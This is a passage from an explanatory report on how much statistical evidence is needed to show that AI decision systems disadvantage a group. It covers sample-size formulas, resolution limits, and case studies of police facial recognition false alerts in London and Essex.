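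Coory and colleagues argue that the number of comparisons is a guess, and that investigators should state how plausible they thought a common cause was before they saw the count. Under one moderately sceptical starting assumption, they estimated that the women's risk was 1.2 to 3 times normal. *R* serves the same purpose in Ioannidis's formula. Nobody knows its value for cancer clusters, and a researcher who assumes a higher value will believe more of the findings.

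### What the 13% leaves open

Goodman and colleagues' confirmation rate of 13% is therefore neither a false-alarm rate nor proof that the other 87% of suspected increases were imaginary. The rate alone can't reveal how many real increases the tests missed. Suppose the tests had a false-alarm rate of 5%. The 72 confirmed increases among the 567 suspected ones would then fit any of these accounts, depending on the power of the tests:

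| Power | Real and confirmed | False alarms | Real but missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 47 | 25 | 12 |
| 39% | 50 | 22 | 78 |
| 20% | 58 | 14 | 233 |

If the tests were strong, about a tenth of the suspected increases were real and investigators found most of them. If the tests were weak, half were real and investigators missed four out of five of those. Published power studies suggest that tests as strong as the top row assumes are unlikely for small communities with modest risks, but they don't establish that the tests were as weak as the bottom row assumes. Residents chose the places after seeing the cases, which probably pushed the false-alarm rate above 5%. If it reached 13%, the results would be consistent with none of the suspected increases being real. The looser rule for Texas adds to the doubt.

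The investigated places were also not a fair sample of the suspicious ones. Gawande reports that only 1% to 3% of cluster alarms led to an expensive on-site investigation, and that pressure from the media, politicians and angry residents determined which ones, rather than the strength of the evidence. Investigators did find effects where the exposed population was large. The Chernobyl disaster exposed hundreds of thousands of people to radiation, and scientists showed that thyroid cancer in children later rose more than a hundredfold.

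### Cancer clusters and AI decisions

Someone who suspects an AI system of harming a subgroup faces several of the same obstacles. The subgroup may be small even when the system affects many people. A hiring tool may screen a million applicants but only a few dozen from one ethnic minority at one employer, and a doubled rejection rate among them can be as hard to confirm as a doubled leukaemia rate in a small town. Suspicion also usually comes before data, as it did in McFarland.

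Investigators in both fields often can't get the records they need. Many health agencies can't publish tables for small areas, because a cell with one or two cases might identify a patient. Ozonoff, Jeffery and colleagues simulated 3,000 data sets and found that grouping cases by area reduced statistical power, from nearly 100% with exact locations to about 40% with the coarsest grouping. An AI operator that releases only national or yearly totals could hide a local disparity in the same way, whatever its motive. Cancer investigators at least have registries, which record nearly every case in a standard form and supply the expected rate. Outside investigators of AI systems usually have nothing comparable.

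In other respects, AI decisions are much easier to study than cancer, partly because they are frequent. The police face matcher has a false-match rate of 0.04% for white subjects, so about 7,500 searches for white people who aren't in the database should produce three false matches. That is the number of leukaemia cases expected in Wartenberg's town over five years. British police run 7,500 searches of all kinds in about nine days.

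Exposure is also easier to establish for AI systems than for pollutants. Epidemiologists have to reconstruct who drank from which well, often from old addresses or people's memories. An AI operator can log which people its system scored, when, and with what result. Outsiders may not be able to see that log, but an auditor or regulator who obtains it doesn't have to guess who was exposed. A loan refusal also happens on the day of the decision, while cancer can take years to appear. Some errors still stay hidden, such as refusing a loan to someone who would have repaid it.

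Finally, investigators can sometimes repeat a test. In the 1,000 towns, an agency could retest the 37 flagged towns on a fresh five years of data. About one false alarm and one or two real clusters would pass both tests, so the share of findings that are real would rise from one in nine to nearly 60%. *Most Published Research Findings Are False*, a follow-up to Ioannidis's paper, makes the same point about repeated positive results in science. But the agency would have to wait five years, and it would lose most of the real clusters it had found. Someone with query (black-box) access to an AI system could collect a second sample in an afternoon and make it large enough to avoid most of the misses. That sample would describe the system only as it runs that day, and the operator may have changed it since the decisions that prompted the complaint.

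## How many decisions are needed to show a disparity?

Investigators testing an AI system can sometimes choose how many decisions to collect. When they can't, they still need to know what the available number could reveal. Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, name four things that determine how many decisions are needed: the false-alarm rate, the power, the variability of the outcome and the smallest difference worth detecting. Convention usually supplies the first two. For a yes-or-no decision, the variability follows from the rates. The investigator has to choose the smallest difference worth detecting, because that is a judgement about harm that a statistician can't make for them.

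### Deriving the number

Suppose the lender truly approves a share $p_1$ of group A and $p_2$ of group B, and an investigator collects *n* decisions from each. The gap between the two samples will land near the true gap, with a standard error of

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

Each $p(1-p)$ term measures how unpredictable a single decision is. It peaks at 0.25 when the system approves half the people, and shrinks towards zero as the approval rate approaches 0% or 100%, because nearly every decision then has the same outcome.

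A test at the 5% level calls a gap significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true gap sat exactly on that line, about half of all samples would fall short of it, so the power would be only 50%. For 80% power the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors further out, since 80% of a normal curve lies above the point 0.84 standard errors below its centre. The true gap must therefore equal 1.96 + 0.84, or 2.80, standard errors. Solving for *n* gives

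$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

For approval rates of 50% and 40%, the required sample is 7.84 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385 decisions per group. At that size the standard error of the gap is about 3.6 points, so an observed gap has to exceed 7 points to be significant. If the true gap is 10 points, about four samples in five will show a significant one.

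Hickey and colleagues use a slightly different version, with the pooled approval rate in the 1.96 part, as in the p-value calculation for the lender, and get 388. The difference hardly matters, because both versions need the true rates, which the investigator doesn't know. Singh and colleagues suggest estimating those rates from the model's training data, an earlier audit or a small pilot sample, and treat the answer as a rough guide.

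| True rates | Gap in points | Decisions needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% against 40% | 10 | 385 |
| 50% against 45% | 5 | 1,560 |
| 10% against 8% | 2 | 3,210 |
| 2% against 1% | 1 | 2,320 |
| 0.2% against 0.1% | 0.1 | 23,500 |

The first two rows show that detecting half the gap takes about four times the data, because the gap is squared in the calculation. The first and third rows have the same ratio, 0.8, so they get the same result under the four-fifths rule. But an investigator needs more than eight times as many decisions for the employer that interviews 10% of one group and 8% of another as for the lender.

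Stricter conventions require more decisions. Raising the power to 90% replaces 0.84 with 1.28 and increases the lender's number from 385 to 515. Keeping 80% power but lowering the false-alarm rate to 1% replaces 1.96 with 2.58 and increases the number to 573. As Gan (2025) points out in *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research*, the usual pairing of a 5% false-alarm rate with a 20% miss rate reflects a greater concern with false alarms. Researchers sometimes allow a higher false-alarm rate when they worry more about misses. For instance, they commonly accept a 10% rate when they combine many medical studies and check whether the results conflict. That rate would cut the lender's number to 303. Committing in advance to look for a disparity in only one direction, as the cancer agencies' tests did, would have the same effect.

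### The rule of seventy harms

The last two rows of the table describe almost the same amount of evidence, about 70 expected harms each, although the last row needs about ten times as many people. With 2,320 people per group and harm rates of 2% and 1%, an investigator expects about 46 harms in one group and 23 in the other. With 23,500 people per group and rates of 0.2% and 0.1%, the investigator expects 47 and about 24.

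This happens because $1-p$ is close to 1 when a harm is rare, so each $p(1-p)$ term is almost equal to *p*. If one group's harm rate is *p* and the other's is 2*p*, the formula becomes

$$n \approx \frac{7.84 \times (p+2p)}{p^2} = \frac{23.5}{p}$$

Multiplying the number of decisions per group by the combined rate, 3*p*, gives about 70 harms, whatever the value of *p*. Data on people the system didn't harm add almost nothing except to show that the two groups were equally exposed.

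If two equally exposed groups face the same risk, each new harm is equally likely to fall on either group, like a fair coin toss. If one group faces double the risk, two-thirds of the harms should fall on it. Telling these two cases apart takes about 70 harms, however much time passes between them. Some formulas for planning survival studies in medicine likewise give the required number of events instead of the number of patients, as Hickey and colleagues note.

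For a harm that is *k* times as common in one group, the total becomes

$$7.84 \times \left(\frac{k+1}{k-1}\right)^2$$

Showing that one group's rate is 1.25 times as high as another's takes about 640 harms. A rate 1.5 times as high takes about 200, three times about 31, and ten times about 12. Below a few dozen harms the normal curve is a rough approximation, but these figures are the right order of magnitude.

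The police face matcher shows how much the required sample depends on the size of the disparity. For its measured false match rates of 0.04% for white subjects and 4.0% for Asian subjects, the formula gives about 195 searches per group, all for people who aren't in the database. Those searches would produce about eight false matches among Asian subjects and probably none among white subjects. If the Asian rate had been 0.08%, only double the white rate, the investigator would need about 58,800 such searches per group. Even if all British police searches were split evenly between the two groups, collecting that many would take nearly five months.

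The figure of 70 harms assumes groups of equal size. If the higher-risk group makes up a tenth of the people exposed, the investigator needs between 125 and 180 harms, depending on the version of the formula used.

### What a hundred decisions can show

The formula also gives the power for a given number of decisions. With the running example's 100 decisions per group, power is just under 30%, which is why the lender's non-significant result is so uninformative.

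That calculation assumes that the true gap equals the observed one, and Gan warns against relying on power figures calculated this way. They follow directly from the p-value, so they add no information beyond it and will always look low when the result is not significant.

The minimum detectable disparity avoids this problem because it depends on the sample size, not on the gap the investigator found. With 100 decisions per group and a 50% approval rate in group A, it is about 20 points, so group B's rate would have to be 31% or lower for an 80% chance of a significant result.

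| Decisions per group | Approval rate distinguishable from 50% | Harm rate distinguishable from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 31% or lower | about 10% or higher |
| 1,000 | 44% or lower | 2.7% or higher |
| 10,000 | 48% or lower | 1.4% or higher |

An audit of 100 people per group that reports "no significant disparity" has ruled out little besides very large disparities. If the harm normally affects 1% of people, the audit could easily have missed a rate five times as high in one group.

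In *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, Borchers found the same weakness in audits of educational software that predicts, for example, which students will drop out. He simulated audits of a model's AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. His test sets had between 100 and 2,000 records, typical of the field. With 1,000 records split equally, the test reached 80% power only if the two groups' AUCs differed by at least 0.1, such as 0.8 against 0.7. Detecting a difference of 0.05 often required well over 2,000 records. When one group made up 90% of the records, or when 90% had the same outcome, power was low even with 2,000 records and a 0.1 difference. Borchers suggests that this may be why studies of similar models have reached conflicting conclusions about bias.

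### When one group is much smaller

Most populations don't divide into equal halves. With $n_1$ people from one group and $n_2$ from the other, the standard error becomes

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}$$

More data on the majority shrinks only the first term. Even with unlimited majority data, detecting a gap of 50% against 40% requires 7.84 × 0.24 / 0.01, or about 190 minority decisions. With only 100 minority decisions, an investigator has about 30% power when comparing them with 100 majority decisions and 49% when comparing them with 1,000. The limit is about 53%, however much majority data is added. An operator that says its audit covered a million customers has disclosed very little about which disparities the audit could detect unless it also gives the size of the smallest group.

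Random sampling requires many records when one group is small. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size*, which presents a method for planning medical prediction models, illustrates this with a data set of 20,413 people, of whom 14,774 were White, 1,584 Black and 508 Asian. A random sample of 511, the minimum a standard planning tool recommended for the whole group, would contain about 370 White, 40 Black and 13 Asian people. To detect a gap between 50% in one group and 40% in the other, an investigator sampling at random would need about 7,800 records to compare White and Asian people and about 2,700 to compare White and Black people.

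An investigator who can pick whom to sample should therefore take more of the minority than its share of the population. Singh and colleagues give a rule for how many. Let σ be the standard deviation of the measure in each group, which for an approval rate is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The smallest total sample comes from giving the first group a share of

$$\frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_1+\sigma_2}$$

For the lender, the two standard deviations are 0.50 and 0.49, so the investigator should split the sample almost equally. Singh and colleagues applied the rule to a model that predicts from US census survey data whether someone earns more than $50,000. The model predicted a high income for 44% of white people and 35% of Black people, and detecting that gap took 855 people in total. Because Black people made up 7% of the data, a random sample would have needed about 3,400 people for the same power.

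When a harm is rare in one group, the rule is less reliable and equal sample sizes are safer. For the face matcher, the rule would assign about 212 searches to Asian subjects and only 22 to white subjects, because the white rate is so low that results hardly vary from search to search. But an investigator who found no false matches in those 22 searches couldn't rule out a white rate of 4%, which would produce the same result about 41% of the time.

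### Error rates need true outcomes and more people

An investigator can't compare error rates without knowing which decisions were wrong. Lenders never learn whether the applicants they refused would have repaid, but people who test a face matcher can identify its errors because they know whose photograph they submitted.

Even when the investigator knows who would have repaid, an error rate uses only part of the sample. A false-negative rate counts only people who should have been approved. Suppose the lender's model wrongly refuses 20% of the creditworthy applicants in group A and 30% of those in group B. By the usual formula, the investigator needs about 290 creditworthy people from each group to detect this gap. In the running example, half of group A and 40% of group B would repay, so finding them takes about 580 applicants from A and 730 from B. The total is about 1,310 applicants, compared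 with 770 to detect an equally large gap in approval rates.

Singh and colleagues' formula divides each group's variance by the share of its members who count towards the rate. The income model correctly identified 79% of white high earners and 68% of Black high earners, an 11-point gap in the true-positive rate. Detecting that gap took 1,379 people, about 1.6 times as many as detecting the smaller, 9-point gap in predicted high incomes. If the gaps had been the same size, it would have taken more than twice as many. The groups also differed by 3 points in how often the model correctly identified people on lower incomes, and detecting that gap took 6,540 people.

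Auditors often set minimum group sizes well below these numbers. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) tested whether the verdicts of fairness audits change when a computer runs the same model under different numerical settings. It compared error rates for groups with at least 100 records, including 30 positives and 30 negatives. If each group has 30 positives and one group's true-positive rate is 80%, the other's has to fall to about 47% for an 80% chance of detecting the disparity. One of the audits compared hospital readmissions by race, with 43 readmissions from 38 patients in one group and 31 from 24 patients in another. The formula assumes independent decisions, and repeat visits or applications by the same person make the effective sample smaller than the number of records.

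The study's audits produced 60 pass-or-fail verdicts on whether a gap was within 5 points. For 17 of them, the confidence interval contained the 5-point limit, so sampling error alone made the verdict uncertain. Six of those 17 verdicts flipped when the numerical settings changed, and none of the other 43 did.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula is for showing that a gap isn't zero, but an investigator may need to show that it exceeds some tolerated amount. Singh and colleagues handle this by subtracting the tolerance from the expected gap before squaring. If the lender's true gap is 10 points and the investigator wants to show that it is more than 5, the number needed per group rises from 385 to about 1,540. They add that a company auditing itself may prefer to swap the hypotheses, so that it has to prove the gap is within tolerance. A small sample then counts against the company,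 whereas in an ordinary test it usually protects the company.

A significant result also gives little information about the size of the gap. An investigator needs about 750 decisions per group to estimate the lender's gap to within 5 percentage points either way, with 95% confidence.

If a fifth of the files lack a group label, the investigator needs to collect 385 / 0.8, or about 480, files per group to make up for them. Hickey and colleagues stress that this correction works only if the labels are missing at random. If people who were refused are less likely to state their ethnicity, the estimate will be biased, and a larger sample will make it more precise without removing the bias.

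Adjusting for legitimate factors usually reduces the usable sample too. For example, matching each applicant from group B with a similar one from group A means discarding everyone who has no good match, so a lender with 385 applicants from each group may have far fewer usable pairs. Investigators need much smaller samples in experiments where they create the pairs themselves by changing only the group signal in an application.

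### Groups of ten

All these calculations rely on the normal curve, which is a poor approximation when a group has only a few approvals or refusals. The traditional alternative is Fisher's exact test. It holds the total number of approvals fixed and adds up the probabilities of every way of dividing them between the two groups that is at least as uneven as the one observed.

If a system approves eight of ten people in one group and three of ten in another, the normal-curve calculation gives a p-value of 0.025 and Fisher's test gives 0.07. The 50-point gap is significant at the 0.05 level under the first test but not the second, which is a good reason to choose the test before looking at the data.

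Fisher's test is conservative. With two groups of ten, only a few results are possible, so the p-value moves in large jumps and can rarely land close to 5%. *Do Baseline P-Values Follow a Uniform Distribution in Randomised Trials?* simulated 10,000 such comparisons and found only a handful of different p-values. If both groups have a 50% chance of approval, Fisher's test at the 5% level produces a false alarm only about 1.3% of the time, but this caution also makes it miss more real disparities. *Conditional and Unconditional Tests (and Sample Size) Based on Multiple Comparisons* reports that exact tests that don't treat the total number of approvals as fixed tend to be less conservative and more powerful.

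Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, propose choosing the method by the size of the group. They count approvals and refusals inside the group and among everyone else. If all four counts are at least 30, they use a test based on the normal curve. Otherwise they use a Bayesian estimate, which starts with a flat prior that treats every combination of approval rates as equally plausible and updates it with the observed counts. They then draw thousands of pairs of approval rates from the updated distribution and record the gap in each pair. The middle 95% of those gaps form a "credible interval", and the test reports a disparity if the interval excludes zero.

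They show what can go wrong otherwise, using two people in census income data, both girls under 18 whose race was recorded as "other". The model predicted a low income for both. The normal-curve method treated the rate of zero out of two as if it never varied, and gave a 95% interval of only −20.4 to −19.2 points for the gap with everyone else. Bootstrapping, a popular alternative that resamples the same data thousands of times, gave the identical interval. The Bayesian interval ran from −19 to +49 points. For the 1,522 Black people in the data, all three methods agreed to within about half a point.

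In a tiny group, however, the Bayesian answer depends heavily on the prior. When Ferrara and colleagues replaced the flat prior with ones based on the training data, the upper end of the interval for the two girls fell from +49 points to between 0 and +4. The risk estimate for the Brisbane breast cancers also depended on a starting assumption. An auditor using this method on a small group should publish the prior and show how the result changes under other priors.

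### The resolution limit

Some groups are so small that no test could find a disparity, however badly the system treats them. Ferrara and colleagues call this the resolution limit, and they calculate how many refusals a group would need before their test detects a disadvantage. The number rises with the overall refusal rate. A group of ten would need six refusals if the overall rate is 30%, eight if it is 40%, and nine if it is 50%.

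In the extreme case, the system refuses every member of the group. Suppose the rest of the population is large and its refusal rate is *q*. With a flat prior, after *n* refusals in *n* decisions, the probability that the group's true refusal rate is *q* or lower is $q^{n+1}$. The 95% interval for the difference between the two rates excludes zero only if that probability is below 2.5%.

| Refusal rate for everyone else | Smallest group in which universal refusal is significant |
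|---|---|
| 30% | 3 |
| 50% | 5 |
| 90% | 35 |
| 95% | 71 |
| 99% | 367 |

The 90% row matches the figure of 35 that Ferrara and colleagues report. The last row shows a serious problem for hiring, where a popular employer might reject 99% of applicants. Its software could reject all 300 applicants from one ethnic minority and the test would not detect a disparity, because a fair system would also reject all 300 about 5% of the time. Ferrara calls the region below the limit the "no-power zone".

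A sample that clears the limit can still miss a real disparity. Suppose a system refuses 80% of one group and 50% of everyone else, and the group has ten members. The test needs at least nine refusals in the group to show a disparity, and that would happen only 38% of the time.

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* measured how detection improves with group size by planting a disparity in artificial data. The model had a true-positive rate of 85% for a large reference group and 70% for the affected groups. The test detected this gap 9% of the time in groups with five positive cases, 52% of the time with 30, and 95% of the time with 120. The two-rate formula predicts roughly the same pattern, with 11%, 43% and 95%. The 9% detection rate for groups of five is only slightly above the false-positive rate, since the same test flagged about 7% of groups with no planted gap.

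The study also audited models trained on a well-known set of 1,000 German loan records, with half held out for testing. The audits found a significant gap in true-positive rates for an average of 0.3 subgroups out of about 31, which were defined by combinations of sex, age and foreign-worker status. Because a few hundred people were divided among so many subgroups, this result is weak evidence that the models treated the subgroups equally.

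An investigator whose group falls below the limit can sometimes measure a different outcome. Hickey and colleagues suggest that researchers who can't recruit enough patients choose an outcome that occurs more often, or pool their data with other centres. For the employer that rejects 99% of applicants, the investigator could compare the groups' pass rates at the first automated screen, which might be around 30%. A disparity at that screen isn't necessarily a disparity in job offers, because a later stage could remove it or make it worse.

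Where no such outcome exists, *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends using evidence about the process: the rules the system follows, the features it uses, how a protected characteristic could affect the result, and documented practice. The tenants who sued SafeRent relied partly on such evidence to challenge its use of credit history, an argument that doesn't get weaker when the group is small.

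## What can a handful of known harms or complaints show?

Few harms may be recorded even for a large group. London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) uses live facial recognition, which is separate from its system for searching custody photographs. Cameras scan everyone who walks past, and software compares each face with a watchlist of wanted people. If the similarity score passes a threshold, an officer receives an alert and decides whether to stop the person. The watchlist holds about 17,000 people, according to The Star's *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026).

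In the year to September 2025, the Met scanned more than 3 million faces and received 2,077 alerts (Jacques, 2025, *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report*). Ten alerts were false, meaning they flagged the wrong person, and eight of those ten people were Black. The force said in its annual report that the figure was "based on a very small sample size" and that any imbalance was not statistically significant, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*.

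### Eight out of ten

A binomial test can check that claim. If the system wrongly flags all innocent passers-by equally often, each false alert is a random draw from the people scanned. The chance that it falls on a Black person is then *s*, the Black share of the people scanned, and the chance that at least eight out of ten do is

$$P = 45s^8(1-s)^2 + 10s^9(1-s) + s^{10}$$

| Black share of people scanned | Chance of eight or more out of ten | Estimated false-alert rate for Black people, relative to everyone else |
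|---|---|---|
| 13.5% | 0.0004% | 26 times |
| 27% | 0.07% | 11 times |
| 34% | 0.4% | 8 times |
| 40% | 1.2% | 6 times |
| 50% | 5.5% | 4 times |

The first row uses Black people's share of London's population, 13.5%. The result stops being significant at the 5% level only when *s* reaches about 49%, or 44% in a two-sided test. So the police claim depends on the ethnic mix of the people scanned, and the passage that the BBC quotes doesn't give that mix or name a statistical test.

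The Met does send its vans to areas with more Black residents than average, which accounted for 92 of its 180 deployments in 2024, according to the London Assembly's *Over half of all facial recognition deployments last year* (2025). Among the examples it lists, Thornton Heath in Croydon has the highest Black share, at 40.1%. If half of the faces came from places like Thornton Heath and the other half matched the London average, *s* would be about 27%, and the chance of eight or more would be 0.07%.

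People on a shopping street aren't a sample of local residents, though. Police scanned more than a million faces in Westminster in 2025, many in tourist areas such as the West End, according to Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop*. They also scanned crowds heading to the Notting Hill Carnival, which celebrates Caribbean culture. The true share could be above or below 27%. But the police claim holds only if the combined crowds at 203 deployments had a larger Black share than the population of Thornton Heath.

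The Met can't afterwards look up a group's share of the people scanned, because it deletes the biometric data of people who trigger no alert. In 2024 it couldn't give an ethnic breakdown of the people its officers had spoken to, according to Hyphen (2024). But anyone can stand near a van and count the passers-by in each group. About 385 faces would be enough to estimate the share to within 5 percentage points if each face were an independent draw. People on one street on one afternoon tend to be alike, so the count would have to cover many deployments.

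Comparing false alerts with all alerts could produce the police's answer even if *s* were low. If about half of the 2,077 alerts were for Black people, it would be unremarkable for eight of the ten false ones to be too. But that comparison tests whether an alert about a Black person is less reliable than other alerts, which is the kind of measure Northpointe used to defend COMPAS. The risk to an innocent passer-by is instead the chance of a false alert per face scanned. If the watchlist includes many Black people, many of the correct alerts will also be for Black people, so alerts can be equally reliable for every group even when innocent Black passers-by get more than their share of false ones.

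The choice of denominator also affects how rare the errors seem. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) divides the ten false alerts by the number of faces scanned to get a rate of 0.0003%. Dividing them by the number of alerts instead gives 0.5%, or about one alert in 200.

### Where the vans go and who is on the list

The 13.5% row shows whether Black Londoners receive more false alerts per head of population than other Londoners. They could do so even if the software were equally likely to misidentify people of any race, because the Met chooses where to scan. *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* (Garbett, 2026) reports that 145 of the Met's 231 deployments in 2025 were in wards with a smaller White population share than the London average. Garbett is a London Assembly member who campaigns against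 the technology. The Met's annual report attributes imbalances in alerts to the force's focus on crime hotspots, according to South West Londoner's *Live facial recognition*. That focus explains some of the gap between 13.5% and 80%, but it would explain all of it only if about half the people scanned were Black.

The watchlist is another possible cause. Face matchers mostly confuse people who look alike, so a Black passer-by is more likely to trigger a false alert if the list contains many Black faces. A campaigner at Big Brother Watch, a civil-liberties group, told South West Londoner that the list disproportionately targets ethnic minorities. If so, some of the disparity would remain even if the Met bought better software. The binomial test can't separate these causes.

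Ten cases also can't show how large the gap is. If *s* is 27%, the best estimate is that Black people get false alerts at 11 times the rate of everyone else, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to more than 100. It takes about 70 harms to detect a doubled rate reliably, so ten can reveal only a very large disparity. With so few cases, a couple more can also change the conclusion. If *s* is 40%, two more false alerts, both for people who weren't Black, would raise the chance from 1.2% to 5.7%. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* gives a later figure of 12 false alerts in a year but doesn't break them down by ethnicity.

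That court case arose from a single harm in February 2024, when officers near London Bridge held Shaun Thompson, who works to prevent knife crime, for 30 minutes after a false alert. He and the director of Big Brother Watch challenged the Met's policy. The High Court rejected the challenge in April 2026 and described the risk of race discrimination as "no more than faintly asserted", according to Biometric Update's *London police win legal challenge against live facial recognition deployment*. Thompson's case proves that a false alert can lead to a half-hour detention, but a single case can't show which group faces the greater risk.

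### How a laboratory makes errors on purpose

If live use produces ten errors a year, a test on volunteers would produce almost none. The National Physical Laboratory faced this problem when it tested the Met's software, made by the Japanese company NEC, on the streets of London and Cardiff in 2022. To produce more errors, it used a watchlist of 178,000 images, 20 times the usual size, according to Biometric Update's *Police claims on live facial recognition bias not supported by facts*.

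This works because the software compares each passer-by with every image on the list. Let *f* be the small chance that any one comparison produces a false match, and *N* the number of images. The chance of a false alert for one passer-by is then

$$1-(1-f)^N \approx Nf$$

A watchlist 20 times as long produces about 20 times as many false alerts from the same crowd. In live use, the Met gets about one false alert per 300,000 faces with a list of about 17,000. With 178,000 images and the same settings, it would get one per 29,000 faces. The larger list increases each group's false alerts by the same factor only if its ethnic mix matches that of the lists police actually use.

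Lowering the threshold also produces more false positives. At thresholds of 0.56 and 0.58, the laboratory found significantly more of them among Black subjects than among Asian or white subjects. It found no significant imbalance at 0.6 or above, and no false positives at 0.64, the Met's usual setting. The Met took this as evidence that its system was unbiased at the settings it used. Pete Fussey, a sociologist who has studied police facial recognition for years, objected that the conclusion was based on only seven false positives.

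The arithmetic supports Fussey's objection. Suppose a group accounts for a third of the passes and has three times everyone else's false-match rate, so that it should get 60% of the false matches. With 30 false matches, a one-sided binomial test at the 5% level detects this disparity 90% of the time. With seven, it does so 42% of the time, and with none it can't detect anything. A disparity of constant size would therefore look significant at low thresholds but not at high ones, which is the pattern the laboratory found. A system that becomes fair at high thresholds would produce the same pattern. Raising the threshold protects people in every group by reducing false alerts, but it also removes the evidence about who gets them.

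### Two studies in Essex

Police in Essex, east of London, use different live facial recognition software, made by Corsight. They chose it partly on the basis of tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. In the force's own review, *Equality impact assessment*, Jennings (2026) reports false-match rates of 0.11% for Black women and 0.05% for white women, the highest and lowest of four groups. He calls the difference of 0.06 points a "bias differential" and notes that it was the lowest of any algorithm tested. But the rate for Black women was 2.2 times as high. Detecting a ratio of that size takes about 56 false matches, and Essex had recorded four in live use by February 2026.

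The force also had two outside teams test the software. In February 2025, researchers at the University of Cambridge had 188 volunteers walk past the cameras, which gave 2,251 observations. At the force's operating threshold of 55, the software correctly recognised Black volunteers more often than white ones, by about 10 percentage points, and men more often than women. It also made six false identifications, four of them of Black volunteers. The National Physical Laboratory then ran the software on footage it had collected in 2022. It found no significant difference between groups in missed or false identifications at thresholds of 55, 60 and 65, but significant variation at 50 and below. Essex suspended its deployments between the two sets of results.

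Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* says that neither study found evidence of disproportionate false identifications. In the Cambridge study, that finding rests on six errors, four of which involved Black volunteers. Four out of six is significant at the 5% level if Black volunteers made up less than about 27% of the relevant observations. If they made up a third, four or more would happen by chance 10% of the time, and a significant result would require at least five. With that share, even if Black people's true error rate were three times everyone else's, there would be only a 23% chance of seeing five or six. The false-positive result is therefore unresolved and gives the force little reassurance.

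False positives harm people who aren't on the watchlist, whereas a gap in true positives affects people who are on it. A wanted white man is more likely to walk past undetected than a wanted Black man, and a missing white child is less likely to be found than a missing Black child. Every alert may be correct while the police still catch a larger share of one group's suspects than of another's. This gap is also much easier to detect, because the software recognises most of the people it should and so produces thousands of informative results instead of six.

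Cambridge found a significant gap on that measure and the laboratory didn't, but two results can fall on opposite sides of the 5% significance threshold and still be consistent. Suppose two studies estimate gaps of 10 and 6 points, each with a standard error of 4. Only the first is significant, but the difference between them is 4 points with a standard error of 5.7, which chance could easily produce. Cambridge and the laboratory both found that the software was best at recognising Black men. Essex Police's independent ethics committee advised the force not to favour either report.

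The laboratory's results also varied more between test conditions than between groups. The system recognised 93% of the people it should have at Piccadilly Circus on one day in July 2022 and 84% at Oxford Circus on another, a gap almost as large as the one Cambridge found between Black and white volunteers. If one group walked past mostly in good light, the light alone could create or hide a disparity. The laboratory defined "equitable" as showing no statistically significant bias, so more settings would have counted as equitable if it had tested fewer volunteers. Requiring the force to prove that any gap is smaller than some tolerated amount would remove this incentive to run small tests.

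### Twelve laps each

The Cambridge study's 2,251 observations came from only 188 people, about 12 each. If the watchlist photograph of one volunteer is poor, the software may miss that person every time, so a second lap adds less information than a second person would. Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

Here *m* is the number of observations per person, and ρ, the intraclass correlation, measures how similar one person's results are to each other. It is 0 if another lap by the same person is as informative as a lap by a new person, and 1 if every lap by the same person gives the same result. The effective sample size is the number of observations divided by the design effect.

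| ρ | Design effect | Effective sample from 2,251 observations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2,251 |
| 0.1 | 2.1 | about 1,070 |
| 0.3 | 4.3 | about 520 |
| 0.5 | 6.5 | about 350 |
| 1 | 12 | 188 |

To detect a gap of 85% against 75%, an investigator needs about 250 independent observations per group. If ρ is 0.3, the requirement rises to about 1,060 laps per group, or 88 volunteers at 12 laps each. Two groups of that size would include nearly all of the 188 volunteers, who also differed in age and sex. A 10-point gap is therefore close to the smallest that such a study could reliably detect. Treating every lap as a separate person would make the evidence look much stronger than it was.

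At a ρ of 0.3, doubling each volunteer's laps past the camera from 12 to 24 would raise the effective sample only from about 520 to about 570, while recruiting twice as many volunteers would double it.

The same caution applies to rare errors. If all four false identifications of Black volunteers had come from one person who resembled someone on the watchlist, they would count as little more than one event. The Met's false alerts are better evidence in this respect because they involved ten different people, but they may not be fully independent, since one poor watchlist image can wrongly match several passers-by.

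### What zero harms proves

Some police forces report no errors at all. Sussex Police had 61 alerts with no false positives and described its system as "100 percent" accurate, according to Biometric Update. If the true share of false alerts is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* alerts is $(1-p)^n$. The largest *p* that fits the data reasonably well is the one that would give no errors 5% of the time:

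$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the rule of three, after *n* cases without a harm, the harm rate could still be as high as about 3 in *n*, with 95% confidence. Sussex had no false alerts in 61, so its false alert rate could still be as high as about 5%, or one in 20. The Met's rate was about one in 200, and a force with that rate would have about a three in four chance of seeing no errors in 61 alerts. Early in 2024, one in 40 of the Met's alerts was false, according to a BBC report that Hyphen cites. At that rate, the chance would still be 21%.

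The rule is rough for small numbers, so it is better to solve the equation exactly in those cases. Lindsey Chiswick, who leads the Met's work on facial recognition, told The Star that no false alert had ever led to an arrest. Zero arrests after the ten false alerts in the annual report would be compatible with arrests following as many as 26% of false alerts. A large number of scans doesn't strengthen the claim, because only people whom the system wrongly flags can be wrongfully arrested as a result.

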